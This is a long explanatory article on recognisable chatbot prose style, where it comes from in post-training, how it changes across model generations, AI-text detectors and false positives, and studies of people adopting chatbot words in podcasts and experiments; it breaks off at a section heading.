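# Human writing that sounds like a chatbot, and what it does to the signs of authorship

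## How chatbot prose became recognisable, and what a text says about its author

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluent prose in a recognisable manner. They use some words, sentence patterns and punctuation marks far more often than people did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Journalists tend to call these habits "tells", but *chatbot idiom* is a more neutral term for all of them. A *marker word* is a single word, most famously "delve", whose frequency researchers measure as a sign of chatbot influence.

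Many people now read chatbot prose daily, and they seem to pick up a little of it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that after ChatGPT's release, words it overuses became more common in spontaneous podcast talk. This matters to anyone who draws conclusions about an author from a text's wording, such as a teacher marking essays or a company selling AI-detection software, because those conclusions depend on people and chatbots writing differently.

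### Where the house style comes from

Developers build a large language model, the system behind a chatbot, in two broad stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers little by little so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, will continue almost any passage in roughly the same style, but it is not much use for answering questions. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

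Most of chatbots' recognisable style seems to come from post-training. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 words of about 8,300 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the output with what the human author had written next. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical constructions at close to human rates, but the post-trained versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. They used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as the human authors, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness") up to twice as often. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs.

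An invented passage, in the manner of a chatbot of about 2024, has most of the familiar idioms in two sentences:

> The reopening of the town library is not just a renovation — it's a testament to the community's resilience. Visitors can delve into local history, explore intricate displays, and reconnect with old friends, underscoring the pivotal role of shared spaces.

"Testament", "delve", "intricate", "underscoring" and "pivotal" are marker words. The first sentence follows the pattern "not just X, it's Y", which rejects a modest description in favour of a grander one, and an em dash (the long dash) joins its halves. The second sentence lists three activities and ends with a participial clause about importance. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* lists the em dash, the list of three and the "not just X" pattern among the signs of AI writing. People used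 all of these long before chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, traces the pattern of statement and correction to classical rhetoric, where it is called epanorthosis. A person might well use any one of these features, but is less likely to use eight or nine in forty words.

Human ratings may push a model towards words like "intricate" because raters slightly prefer text that contains them. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model each complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained version's. They then showed 30 pairs of abstracts to people in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit raters. The abstracts in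 each pair were alike in length and content, but one had many of the suspected overused words and the other had few. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

That preference is statistically reliable over 4,039 ratings but very small, even though Juzek and Ward picked pairs that differed as much as possible. They argue that training on huge numbers of ratings turns a slight preference into a strong habit. This is an inference, because the experiment measured only the ratings. Juzek (2026) later linked word overuse to preference training in six model families, which at least makes it unlikely that the first result was a quirk of Llama.

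OpenAI has documented one case where a small incentive grew into a habit. The company's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The cause was a reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with such creatures above similar answers without them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to the other modes during training. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

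### The idioms change with each generation

The library passage would be a poor imitation of a chatbot in late 2026. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 scientific abstracts that predate ChatGPT, and found that the newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate". Reinhart told WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that some of the patterns from the 2024 work have shrunk or disappeared in later versions of ChatGPT.

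The change in chatbot prose goes beyond a few well-known words. For *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) took texts that Improta and colleagues had generated with six models for a 2024 collection, and gave the same prompts to six other models in 2026. They counted the 150 most frequent words in the texts about health misinformation and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of texts varies most. All six models in the 2024 set fell on one side and five of the six in the 2026 set on the other, although the calculation included no dates. The exception, Mistral-Nemo, was released in mid-2024, so its position matches its release date. Words such as "individuals", "significant" and "promote" marked the older style, which was formal and full of nouns. "Because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but" marked the newer style, which is more direct and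 argumentative. The analysis covers one topic and several of the models are small, so the exact words probably would not carry over to other subjects.

Models of the same age also differ from each other. In the same texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions ("don't", "it's") per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics. It lists nearly 13,000 words, phrases and patterns that the models overuse, 65% of them specific to one company's models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" 12 times as often as human writers. Claude Opus 5 uses "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often. Only 45% of the idioms in Astra and its predecessor,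 GPT-5.6 Sol, are common to both.

Meanwhile the em dash, the best-known sign, has nearly disappeared from some models. Astra's rate of em dashes is 88% below that of human writers before ChatGPT, so if either a person or Astra wrote a text, an em dash now counts in favour of the person. Claude's Fable line averaged 6.4 em dashes per answer until version 5.2, which averages about one per twenty answers, according to test results in 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "Claude has given up 99% of its em dashes". Losing one idiom does not make a model sound human, though. The same tests gave Fable 5.2 only a 25% chance of seeming the more natural of the two versions. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite still found 2,548 idioms in Opus 5.5. Graphite's threshold is low, at twice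 the human rate. It also used one fixed prompt that did not ask the models to write like people, so the totals describe default behaviour.

Linguists have begun to describe what replaced the old idioms. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, in chat, coding sessions and essays. All nine gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail") more often than human writers did, and used more word pairs that are rare or absent in human text. In conversation, most also stacked nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and left out an optional "that". Nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") were more common in the models' sentences than in paraphrases made by translating them into Japanese and back. The economist Goldsmith-Pinkham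 (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, mentions the words and stock phrases "load-bearing", "genuinely" and "smoking gun".

Clark and colleagues suspect a different part of post-training here. Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where space is limited and a correct answer earns the reward whether or not anyone can follow the wording. This favours short, dense phrasing. To test the idea, Clark's team trained a model further with a penalty for length. It shifted towards the shorter of two equivalent constructions, even in constructions that the extra training had not covered. The result makes the mechanism plausible, but outsiders cannot easily establish whether it explains the commercial models, because the companies do not publish enough detail about their training.

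### What readers used to infer

An *authorship signal* is any feature of a text that readers or software use to infer who or what wrote it, or how much effort it took. Before chatbots, prose gave evidence of who the author was, that the author was a person, and how much effort and skill went into the writing.

Identity rests on the *idiolect*, the habits of language by which one person's writing can be told from another's. Nobody pays much attention to how often they write "of" or "but", so those rates stay fairly steady from one topic to the next and are hard to fake. The idea of telling authors apart by counting is old. T. C. Mendenhall published "The characteristic curves of composition", on the mix of long and short words in an author's prose, in *Science*, in 1887. A common modern measure is Burrows's Delta. The analyst takes the *n* most frequent words in a collection and works out,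 for each text, how many standard deviations its rate for each word lies above or below the average. That number is *z*. The distance between texts A and B is then the average gap:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

If one author uses "but" 1.5 standard deviations more than average and another uses it 0.5 less, that word adds 2 to the sum. A small Delta suggests a single author. The method works on chatbots as well. Rudnicka, in an earlier study of texts about diabetes, found that a random tenth of ChatGPT's output lay 0.92 from ChatGPT's texts as a whole and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's texts lay 0.84 from Gemini's and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. (Each sample was itself part of the set it matched, which must shrink the smaller distances somewhat.)

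Readers once hardly had to infer that a person had written a text. Form letters and automatic weather reports existed, but only a person could have written a page of connected argument. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) describe human authorship as the former default assumption and point out that for many texts, nobody can now be sure of it.

A clear, well-organised letter used to take time and years of practice, so an employer could treat a good covering letter as some evidence of effort and skill. Chatbots have removed the need for most of that time and practice. Mak and Walasek (2025), as summarised in Reinhart's reading list *LLM style*, analysed 4,820 reports by British psychology students. Words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, and sentences grew more complex, but grades did not change.

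The same inference is now wrong about some careful writers. WHYY interviewed Jenny Campbell, who is deaf and came to rely on writing as a child because she struggled to communicate. Reddit users have accused her of being an AI, or of using one, about a dozen times in five months. She has stopped using em dashes and now puts deliberate mistakes in her posts. This is *avoidance*, in which people drop a word or pattern because others have come to see it as a sign of AI.

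### Tool use and uptake

Suppose an editor receives a report that uses "underscore" four times. The author may have pasted in a chatbot's draft or asked a chatbot to tidy the English. This is *tool use*, where the idiom appears because a chatbot wrote or edited the text. Or the author may have written every word alone, but picked up "underscore" from a year of reading chatbot answers all day. This is *uptake*. The author may also have liked the word since school.

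The finished report is the same in each case, so even a close reading cannot show how it was written. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the author's earlier writing, a record of the drafts, or a setting where a chatbot could hardly have supplied the words. Anderson and colleagues chose unscripted podcasts because they are such a setting.

With tool use, the wording is weak evidence of the author's effort and may be no evidence of their idiolect. With uptake, the author did put in the effort, and the idiolect is still their own, though altered. Trott's *Language models and language change* distinguishes merely encountering more machine-written text from a shift in people's internal sense of language. Only uptake involves that shift.

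Asking whether the author uses chatbots does not settle the matter either. Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who do not use chatbots start writing more like them, because they want to sound influential. Dehghani is explaining a pattern in published text, and the motive is conjecture. Heavy users are the hardest case because they have the most opportunity both to let a chatbot write for them and to absorb its habits.

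### Detectors and false positives

An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates, from a text alone, whether a language model wrote it. Goldsmith-Pinkham describes how the company Pangram builds one. The developers start with text that is certainly human, such as articles from before 2020, and ask a language model to write a counterpart to each piece. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's own illustration, the model receives a paper's title and the first 60 words of a passage, and continues for about 550 words. The developers then train a neural network to tell the human texts from the machine-written ones. They test it on human texts outside the training set, add the ones it got wrong to the training set, and train it again. Finally, they set the cut-off, the score above which the detector labels a text as AI. A higher cut-off misses more machine-written text but wrongly flags fewer human writers.

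Some people can do the same job by eye. Trott reports an experiment in which nine readers judged 30 human and 30 machine-written articles. The five who often used language models for writing were right 92.7% of the time, and the other four were right 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that chatbots have a house style and that readers need long exposure to recognise it.

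A *false positive* is a human-written text that a detector labels as AI-written, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts labelled this way. Reinhart and colleagues trained a simple classifier on grammatical features, and it attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model. At that rate, a teacher who checked 200 human-written essays and acted on the labels would expect to wrongly accuse about 20 students.

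The definition depends on who wrote the text, not on how it sounds. If a student picks up so many chatbot idioms that an essay written without AI looks exactly like a chatbot's, the essay is still human-written, and a detector that flags it has produced a false positive.

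## Chatbot words in unscripted podcasts, 2017 to 2026

Unscripted conversation is the best place to look for people adopting chatbot words, since nobody can paste a chatbot's text into it. Lectures are less reliable because speakers often read from notes that a chatbot could have drafted. Podcasts preserve a great deal of unscripted talk in dated episodes.

About a year after ChatGPT came out, Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin noticed that he was saying "delve" more often and wondered whether other people were too, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. This led to the largest study of chatbot words in unscripted podcasts, which his team has since revised several times. The July 2026 version uses more podcasts than the earlier ones and a stricter test of whether people are speaking without a script.

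### Separating conversation from scripts

Yakura and colleagues sampled 1.4 million English-language episodes, dated January 2017 to April 2026, from a public catalogue of about 4.4 million podcast series. They concentrated on science and technology, where chatbot idioms were already widespread in writing. They also sampled education and business as related subjects, sports as a distant one, and a broad mix from the whole catalogue.

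Software that tells voices apart then checked ten minutes from the middle of each episode. The team kept an episode only if at least two people spoke and the turn passed between them at least four times. This removed monologues, but two hosts can also read a script to each other. To catch scripted conversations, the team relied on the stumbles that are common in unscripted speech, such as "um", repetitions, hesitations and restarts.

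Three research assistants, who did not know what the study was about, listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated each episode from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous). Five stumbles in 30 seconds marked the boundary between scripted and spontaneous speech. The team trained a classifier on these ratings and kept the episodes it scored above 3. At that threshold, the classifier agreed with the human ratings about 90% of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

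The team also transcribed everything itself, using the same version of one program. This mattered because YouTube's ready-made transcripts contain a sudden jump in "um" around May 2020, probably because YouTube switched to software that writes fillers down. A similar switch in late 2022 could have produced a false result.

### Which words count as ChatGPT's

The researchers needed a list of chatbot-favoured words that owed nothing to the podcasts. They took scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to polish, improve or clarify them. A word's *GPT score* compares the edited versions with the originals:

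GPT score = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of edited texts that contain the word and p₀ is the share of originals that do. If 2 of 1,000 originals and 100 of their edited versions contain a word, the odds of meeting it are about 55 times higher after editing, and its score is about 4. "Delve" scores above 4, more than any other word. A score near zero means the models add the word about as often as they remove it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often people used each model or prompt, so the team computed the score under 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

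The top 1% of words by this score, 36 in all, became the test list. It contains familiar marker words such as "meticulous", "underscored" and "intricate", but also "notice", "creation" and "impressive", which few people would suspect. Some words have unrelated uses, such as "swift" in Taylor Swift or the name of Apple's programming language, so the team had a language model check the sense of each occurrence and discard the irrelevant ones before counting.

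### Estimating what "delve" would have done without ChatGPT

Words come in and out of fashion all the time, so simply comparing the use of "delve" before and after November 2022 would show little. Yakura's team needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared, and they borrowed a method from economics called *synthetic control*. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used it to judge California's tobacco-control programme. They mixed other states into an artificial California whose cigarette sales had moved like the real one's before the programme, then measured how the two diverged afterwards. Yakura's team did the same with words in place of states. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the steps were as follows.

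1. Remove the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people say "delve" where they used to say "explore", then "explore" becomes rarer, and a comparison with it would exaggerate the effect. (Scientific American described the controls as synonyms such as "examine", which are the very words that the current version tries to keep out.)
2. Of the remaining words, keep the half with GPT scores closest to zero, since ChatGPT should have affected those least.
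3. From these, pick the 100 whose frequency rose and fell most like that of "delve" over the six years before the release. These are the *donor* words.
4. Find the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that make the mixture of donors follow "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.

The result is an odd recipe:

synthetic "delve" = 0.24 × "arc" + 0.20 × "dose" + 0.16 × "convey" + 0.12 × "trauma" + 0.11 × "Mars" + …

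These five words carry 82% of the weight. They are unrelated to "delve" in meaning, but the method only requires that their frequencies moved like that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. After November 2022, the mixture is still calculated from the donor words' actual frequencies, and the gap between it and the actual frequency of "delve" is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

To test whether such a gap could arise by chance, the team ran the same procedure on each of the 100 donor words, as though ChatGPT had favoured it. "Delve" diverged from its control more than any donor word did, after adjusting for how well each control had fitted beforehand. That gives a p-value of 1 in 101, the lowest this test can produce.

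The size of the gap depends heavily on the topic. The table gives the frequency of "delve" relative to its control in two periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
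| Sample across all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

Only the rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is beyond much doubt. The evidence is borderline for business and suggestive for education, and sports podcasters do not seem to have picked up the word at all. By the winter of 2025–26, "delve" was below its control in every row, but the interval excludes zero only in the sample across all categories, where the word had never clearly risen.

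The rest of the list changed in the same direction, but by less. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 words grew faster (or shrank more slowly) than their controls after the release, and for 13 of them the 95% interval was entirely above zero. The average change in growth rate was small but statistically significant, at 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7% a year. Random sets of words would rarely exceed 3%. Leaving out "delve" barely alters the average.

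The words ChatGPT tends to remove did not become rarer in speech. Use of the words in the bottom 1% of the ranking hardly changed, and the difference was well within the range of chance. This makes sense if people pick up words through exposure. A word they often hear or read comes to mind more easily, but they have little reason to stop saying a word just because a chatbot seldom uses it.

### The same words in 17 well-known podcasts

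Anderson and colleagues at Florida State University studied the same question on a smaller scale and with simpler tools. They chose 17 popular podcasts, most of them about science and technology, and took equal numbers of episodes from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) and after it (2023 to 2025), for a total of 1,326 episodes and 22.07 million words. They started with 34 marker words from earlier research, but 14 of these never occurred in the episodes, which suggests that the list favors words more common in writing than in speech.

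Of the 20 marker words that did occur, 14 became more common and 6 less common. Only five of the rises were statistically significant. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, "strategically" rose by 88%, "align" by 37% and "significant" by 17%. The falls in "crucial" (25%) and "realm" (18%) were also statistically significant. As a group, the marker words became more common (p < 0.001). The team also tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". Of these, 42 rose and 45 fell, and the average change was close to zero.

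"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the Max Planck figure for science and technology, but the word is so rare that the change was not statistically significant. It occurred 2.93 times per million words before 2022 and 4.30 times after, or about 30 times in the older episodes and 50 in the newer ones. At normal speaking speed, a listener would have heard it roughly once in 35 hours of podcast before ChatGPT and once in 24 hours afterwards.

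Written English changed far more than podcast speech. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted words in 44 years of papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" went from 0.07 to 0.64 occurrences per 10,000 words between 2022 and 2024, about a ninefold increase. From such contrasts, Anderson's team concludes that most of the rise in writing probably comes from people using chatbots to write, and a much smaller part from people picking up the words themselves. The comparison between academics writing papers and podcasters chatting is rough, but the gap between ninefold in papers and one and a half times in podcasts is large enough to allow for that.

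The Florida figures have limitations. "Align" probably rose in part because podcasters now talk about aligning AI systems with human values, as the researchers point out. They also matched the two periods by number of episodes, but some shows got longer. Lex Fridman's interviews supply 21% of the words in the older half and 31% in the newer one, so his guests' preference for certain words could look like a change over time.

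The two studies also report different results for some words. "Crucial" and "groundbreaking" are among the twelve words with the clearest shifts in the Max Planck data, but both became rarer in the Florida podcasts. Both results may be right, because Yakura's team measured whether a word's growth changed relative to a control, while Anderson's team measured whether people said it more often. A word already in decline could fall more slowly than its control and still become rarer. Because the studies can differ in this way, the trend for any single word is weak evidence.

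### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

Yakura's team attributes the rise of these words in podcasts to ChatGPT, with qualifications. Anderson's team does not, because it has no estimate of what podcasters would have said without ChatGPT. Several of the marker words were already rising in scientific writing before 2022, and words can spread quickly without chatbots (the team's examples are "touch base" and "awesome"). On this view, chatbots may have picked up words that were already becoming more common and sped up their spread. Anderson's team argues that to settle the question, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record what AI-written text they encountered, how they used chatbots, and how their vocabulary changed.

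Synthetic control deals with part of this objection. If "delve" had been climbing steadily, the mixture of donor words matched to it would have climbed too, and a steady climb would leave no gap. But a word whose rise happened to speed up at the end of 2022 for other reasons could still produce a misleading gap. To check for that, Yakura's team moved the supposed launch date month by month through the years before ChatGPT, each time comparing the 24 months before it with the 18 months after. They tried 28 false dates whose follow-up period ended before the real launch. None gave the 36 words as large an average acceleration as the real date did.

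Coincidence is therefore very unlikely, since an unrelated cause would have had to speed up the use of the same words that GPT models tend to insert, just as ChatGPT appeared. The team also looked at which words shifted most regardless of GPT score. The steepest falls were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", and the rises included "gpu" and "python". These shifts have obvious causes in the news and in technology, while "boast" and "meticulous" have no such link to anything that happened in 2022.

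The estimate for "delve" holds under most changes to the method. The researchers tried dropping the restrictions on donor words, using ten donors instead of a hundred, weighting them by a simpler rule, and using the raw counts. The p-values ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, and 0.09 is the lowest possible with ten donors. When they removed the ten shows that said "delve" most, the increase in its rate stayed at about one and a half times. The method also assumes that ChatGPT hasn't changed how people use the donor words, which can't be tested. If it has, the control no longer estimates how people would speak without ChatGPT. Choosing donors that the models neither favour nor avoid makes a large error unlikely.

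The timing of the rise can link it to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how the words spread. Some speakers will have picked them up from their own chats. Others may never have used a chatbot but have read emails, articles and student essays written by one. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI, thinks this second-hand exposure is now almost impossible to avoid (Fortune, 2025). To illustrate the idea, Yakura's team simulated 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbours' choice between two synonyms. A single source that always used one of the words, and reached only a few per cent of the speakers, also shifted the usage of people with no link to it. A single speaker who always used the same word but had six neighbours had much less effect. The simulation assumes that people copy, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it shows how a few chatbots could affect people who never use them.

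Second-hand exposure to chatbot language still counts as uptake. Preparation is a harder problem, because some of the words recorded could come directly from chatbot use. A guest who asks a chatbot for talking points in the morning may say "delve" in the afternoon, in speech that otherwise sounds spontaneous. Anderson's team acknowledges that hosts sometimes write their questions beforehand and that advertisements in the middle of an episode are hard to remove, though they think these make up only a small part of the recordings. Even a small part could matter, because "delve" occurs only 50 times in 11.6 million words.

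The Max Planck filter has a related gap because it checks only the middle of an episode, while the word counts cover the whole recording, about 54 minutes on average. A single use of a word is enough for an episode to be counted, so a host who reads out a chatbot-written introduction ("today we delve into the science of sleep") and then talks freely for an hour would add one episode to the tally. The data don't show how common this is. It would fit the pattern across categories, since people who make science and business podcasts are probably quicker to use a chatbot for their introductions than people who make football podcasts.

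The best answer to this worry is a randomised experiment in the same paper, in which people who played a picture game with a chatbot went on using its words in their own spoken descriptions. This shows at least that people pick up a chatbot's words and use them without its help. A sensible reading is that ChatGPT very probably caused the rise in the podcasts, that speakers picking up its words explains a good part of it, and that chatbot-written openings and notes may explain some of the rest.

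The findings also cover only English-language podcasts, whose hosts and guests are people who like to talk in public. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) describes research on such words as still largely confined to English, and extends it to other languages through news articles, where the use of AI tools is again hard to rule out. Anderson's team expects that an analysis of rural sermons would find nothing. Most importantly, neither podcast study records whether each speaker uses chatbots. The averages would look the same whether heavy users changed a great deal and everyone else not at all, or everyone changed slightly.

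### Why "delve" fell again

The decline began in writing. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and started to fall in April, just after other researchers had published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "realm" and "pivotal". Anderson found that "delve" dropped in medical abstracts from about 22 occurrences per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. At CHI it had fallen to 0.06 per 10,000 words by 2026, slightly less than before ChatGPT.

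Yakura's team attributes the reversal in speech mainly to avoidance. Listeners judge partly from word choice who a speaker is and which groups they belong to. Once newspapers and social media had made "delve" famous as a chatbot word, saying it could make a person sound inauthentic, so people who had picked it up dropped it. Some may even have begun to say it less than they did before ChatGPT. The team compares this to what linguists call hypercorrection, when people try so hard to speak correctly that they go past the norm. Anderson's team noticed the same reversal, which it calls a "delve-pushback", but says it can only guess at the motive.

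Geng and Trotta favour avoidance as the explanation for the abstracts too, for two reasons. The fall began in April 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, so the new model can't have started it. And use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising. The word is too ordinary to be taken for a sign of AI, so authors had no reason to remove it. Authors can avoid telltale words and still let a chatbot do the writing. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four notorious words while revising abstracts, it used them much less but did not drop them entirely.

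A rival explanation is that the models changed while people kept using them as before. Kosch and colleagues prefer it for the CHI papers, where "intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" rose and fell along with "delve", but "underscore" went from 0.12 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. "Underscore" was also on lists of AI words, so it should have declined too if authors had been removing suspicious words. Kosch and colleagues therefore infer that newer models stopped producing some of the words.

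The Max Planck measurements support the part about the models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited an abstract, the odds that the result contained "delve" were about 380 times those of the original. The figure was 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was 0.7, so GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than human authors do. These numbers also weaken the argument from timing a little, because the GPT-4 Turbo version tested dates from 9 April 2024, and some authors may already have been using a model that produced "delve" less often. But most people were not, since the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 until late May. Even a factor of 40 is also very large. In the abstracts, then, avoidance probably started the decline and the newer models finished it. The two causes cannot be separated in the CHI papers, because authors submit them the September before the conference,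 and by the autumn of 2025 "delve" had been notorious for more than a year and GPT-5 was out.

Chatbots can't remove words from unscripted speech as they can from writing. If they stop using "delve", speakers should at most gradually lose the habit and return to their old rate. A fall below that rate would need another cause. GPT-5 mildly disfavours the word, but that probably isn't the cause, because the words ChatGPT disfavoured in earlier years did not become rarer in podcasts. People avoiding the word would explain such a fall. However, the evidence for a fall below the old rate is one row of the table, with a p-value of 0.05, and its control is a mixture of words like "dose" and "Mars" matched to a period that ended three years earlier. The return to roughly the old rate is much better established, but either a fading habit or avoidance could explain it.

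If podcasters are avoiding "delve", that shows little about what else they have picked up from chatbots. The 36 words come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the best-known ones, so the list would barely detect a podcaster who now talks like a chatbot of 2026. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that counting words was the right method for this stage of the technology, but that he expects differences in word use to become harder to detect as the models mature.

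## Experiments on what people keep when the chatbot is gone

The podcast counts cannot separate heavy users of chatbots from everyone else. Experiments examine individuals more directly. Researchers decide who works with a chatbot, then take it away and look at what people say or write without it. Three such experiments have given rather different answers, mostly because they measured different things.

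### A picture game with a planted vocabulary

Yakura and colleagues preregistered their hypothesis and analysis, then ran their experiment online in April 2026. The 496 participants played a guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The player saw six cartoon pictures, the chatbot was given one of them, and the player typed questions to find out which. Each picture was identified by an object, an action and an attribute, for example a present, someone repairing a lamp, and a fractured vase.

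The chatbot had hidden instructions about what to call these things. The researchers had drawn up 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", and each player met nine of the pairs. The chatbot had to stick to one word from each pair, even when the player had just used the other. If the player asked about the couch, a chatbot with "sofa" on its list answered about the sofa. Other players got the opposite list. The session had five steps:

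1. The player guessed twelve pictures, and described each one aloud after guessing it. Each of the chatbot's nine words came up in four rounds.
2. The player did arithmetic and pattern puzzles for three minutes.
3. The player described three new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present, so that a future player could pick them out.
4. The researchers asked whether the player had noticed anything about the chatbot's language.
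5. The player saw nine more pictures and chose between the two synonyms for each.

During the game, players used a given word 61% of the time if their chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if it had used the synonym. After three minutes of puzzles, on pictures they had never seen, the figures were 58% and 23%. (They don't add up to 100% because people could use both words or neither.) The gap shrank only from 44 points to 36. Each player's word list was assigned at random, so a general preference for a word like "couch" can't explain the gap.

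In the last step, players chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is on a different scale, which makes it look much weaker. If 63% chose a word when their chatbot had used it, then 37% chose it when their chatbot had used the other word, so the comparable gap is 26 points.

Only 15 of the 496 players noticed the chatbot's odd vocabulary, and most of those put it down to regional or stylistic variation. The others noticed nothing or mentioned things like its speed or punctuation. So a short typed exchange can change the words people later speak without their noticing. Players also picked up words by reading and used them in speech, which would have to happen for a chatbot's habits to reach an unscripted podcast.

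### What the game leaves open

The researchers chose pairs in which both words are familiar and about equally formal (though "look at" and "examine", one of the pairs, arguably aren't). Someone can say "sofa" instead of "couch" for ten minutes without losing anything, and no listener will think less of them. "Delve" and "meticulous" are rarer and more formal, and some listeners now associate them with AI. The game shows that people switch easily between two words they already know. It did not test whether they take up a word they hardly ever used, or a sentence pattern such as "not just X, it's Y".

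The new pictures may not show what players would write outside the game. Players described them for someone who would later play the same game, so they might have kept the names that had just worked, as two people tend to do once they have settled on a name for something. If so, a player who wrote "mug" would have gone back to "cup" at home. The forced choice reduces this doubt a little because it asked what players preferred, and the gap was indeed smaller. But it came at the end of the same session.

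Yakura's team describes the effect as *entrenchment*, meaning that repeated exposure has strengthened a word in long-term memory. That seems a strong term for an effect shown only to outlast three minutes of puzzles. The team says a single session can capture only an early signal.

There is also little reason to think that people pick up more language from chatbots than from other people. The experiment had no group that played with a human partner, but the team found that its 36-point effect was similar in size to those in published experiments on pairs of people. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, reached the same conclusion by analysing WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for signs that each side was drifting towards the other's style, both in function words (such as "of" and "but") and in words that carry content. Across eight languages, people moved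 towards ChatGPT's style about as much as people move towards each other's, while ChatGPT moved towards its users' style far more than a person would.

If a chatbot influences a person about as much as a colleague does, the main difference is that a popular chatbot influences far more people. The varied habits of a hundred human partners partly cancel out, but a hundred users of one chatbot are exposed to the same habits. The picture game may overstate the effect of an ordinary chat, though, because its chatbot was instructed never to adopt the player's word. ChatGPT normally imitates its users, which gives them less to imitate. Still, marker words must survive a good deal of this imitation, or nobody would have noticed them.

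Of the 475 players who had used a chatbot before, 81 did so more than five times a day and another 171 more than once a day. The team does not report whether heavy users took up more of the planted words than occasional users. Even that comparison would show only how quickly heavy users pick up a new word today, not what years of use had already done to their vocabulary.

### Two studies that took ChatGPT away

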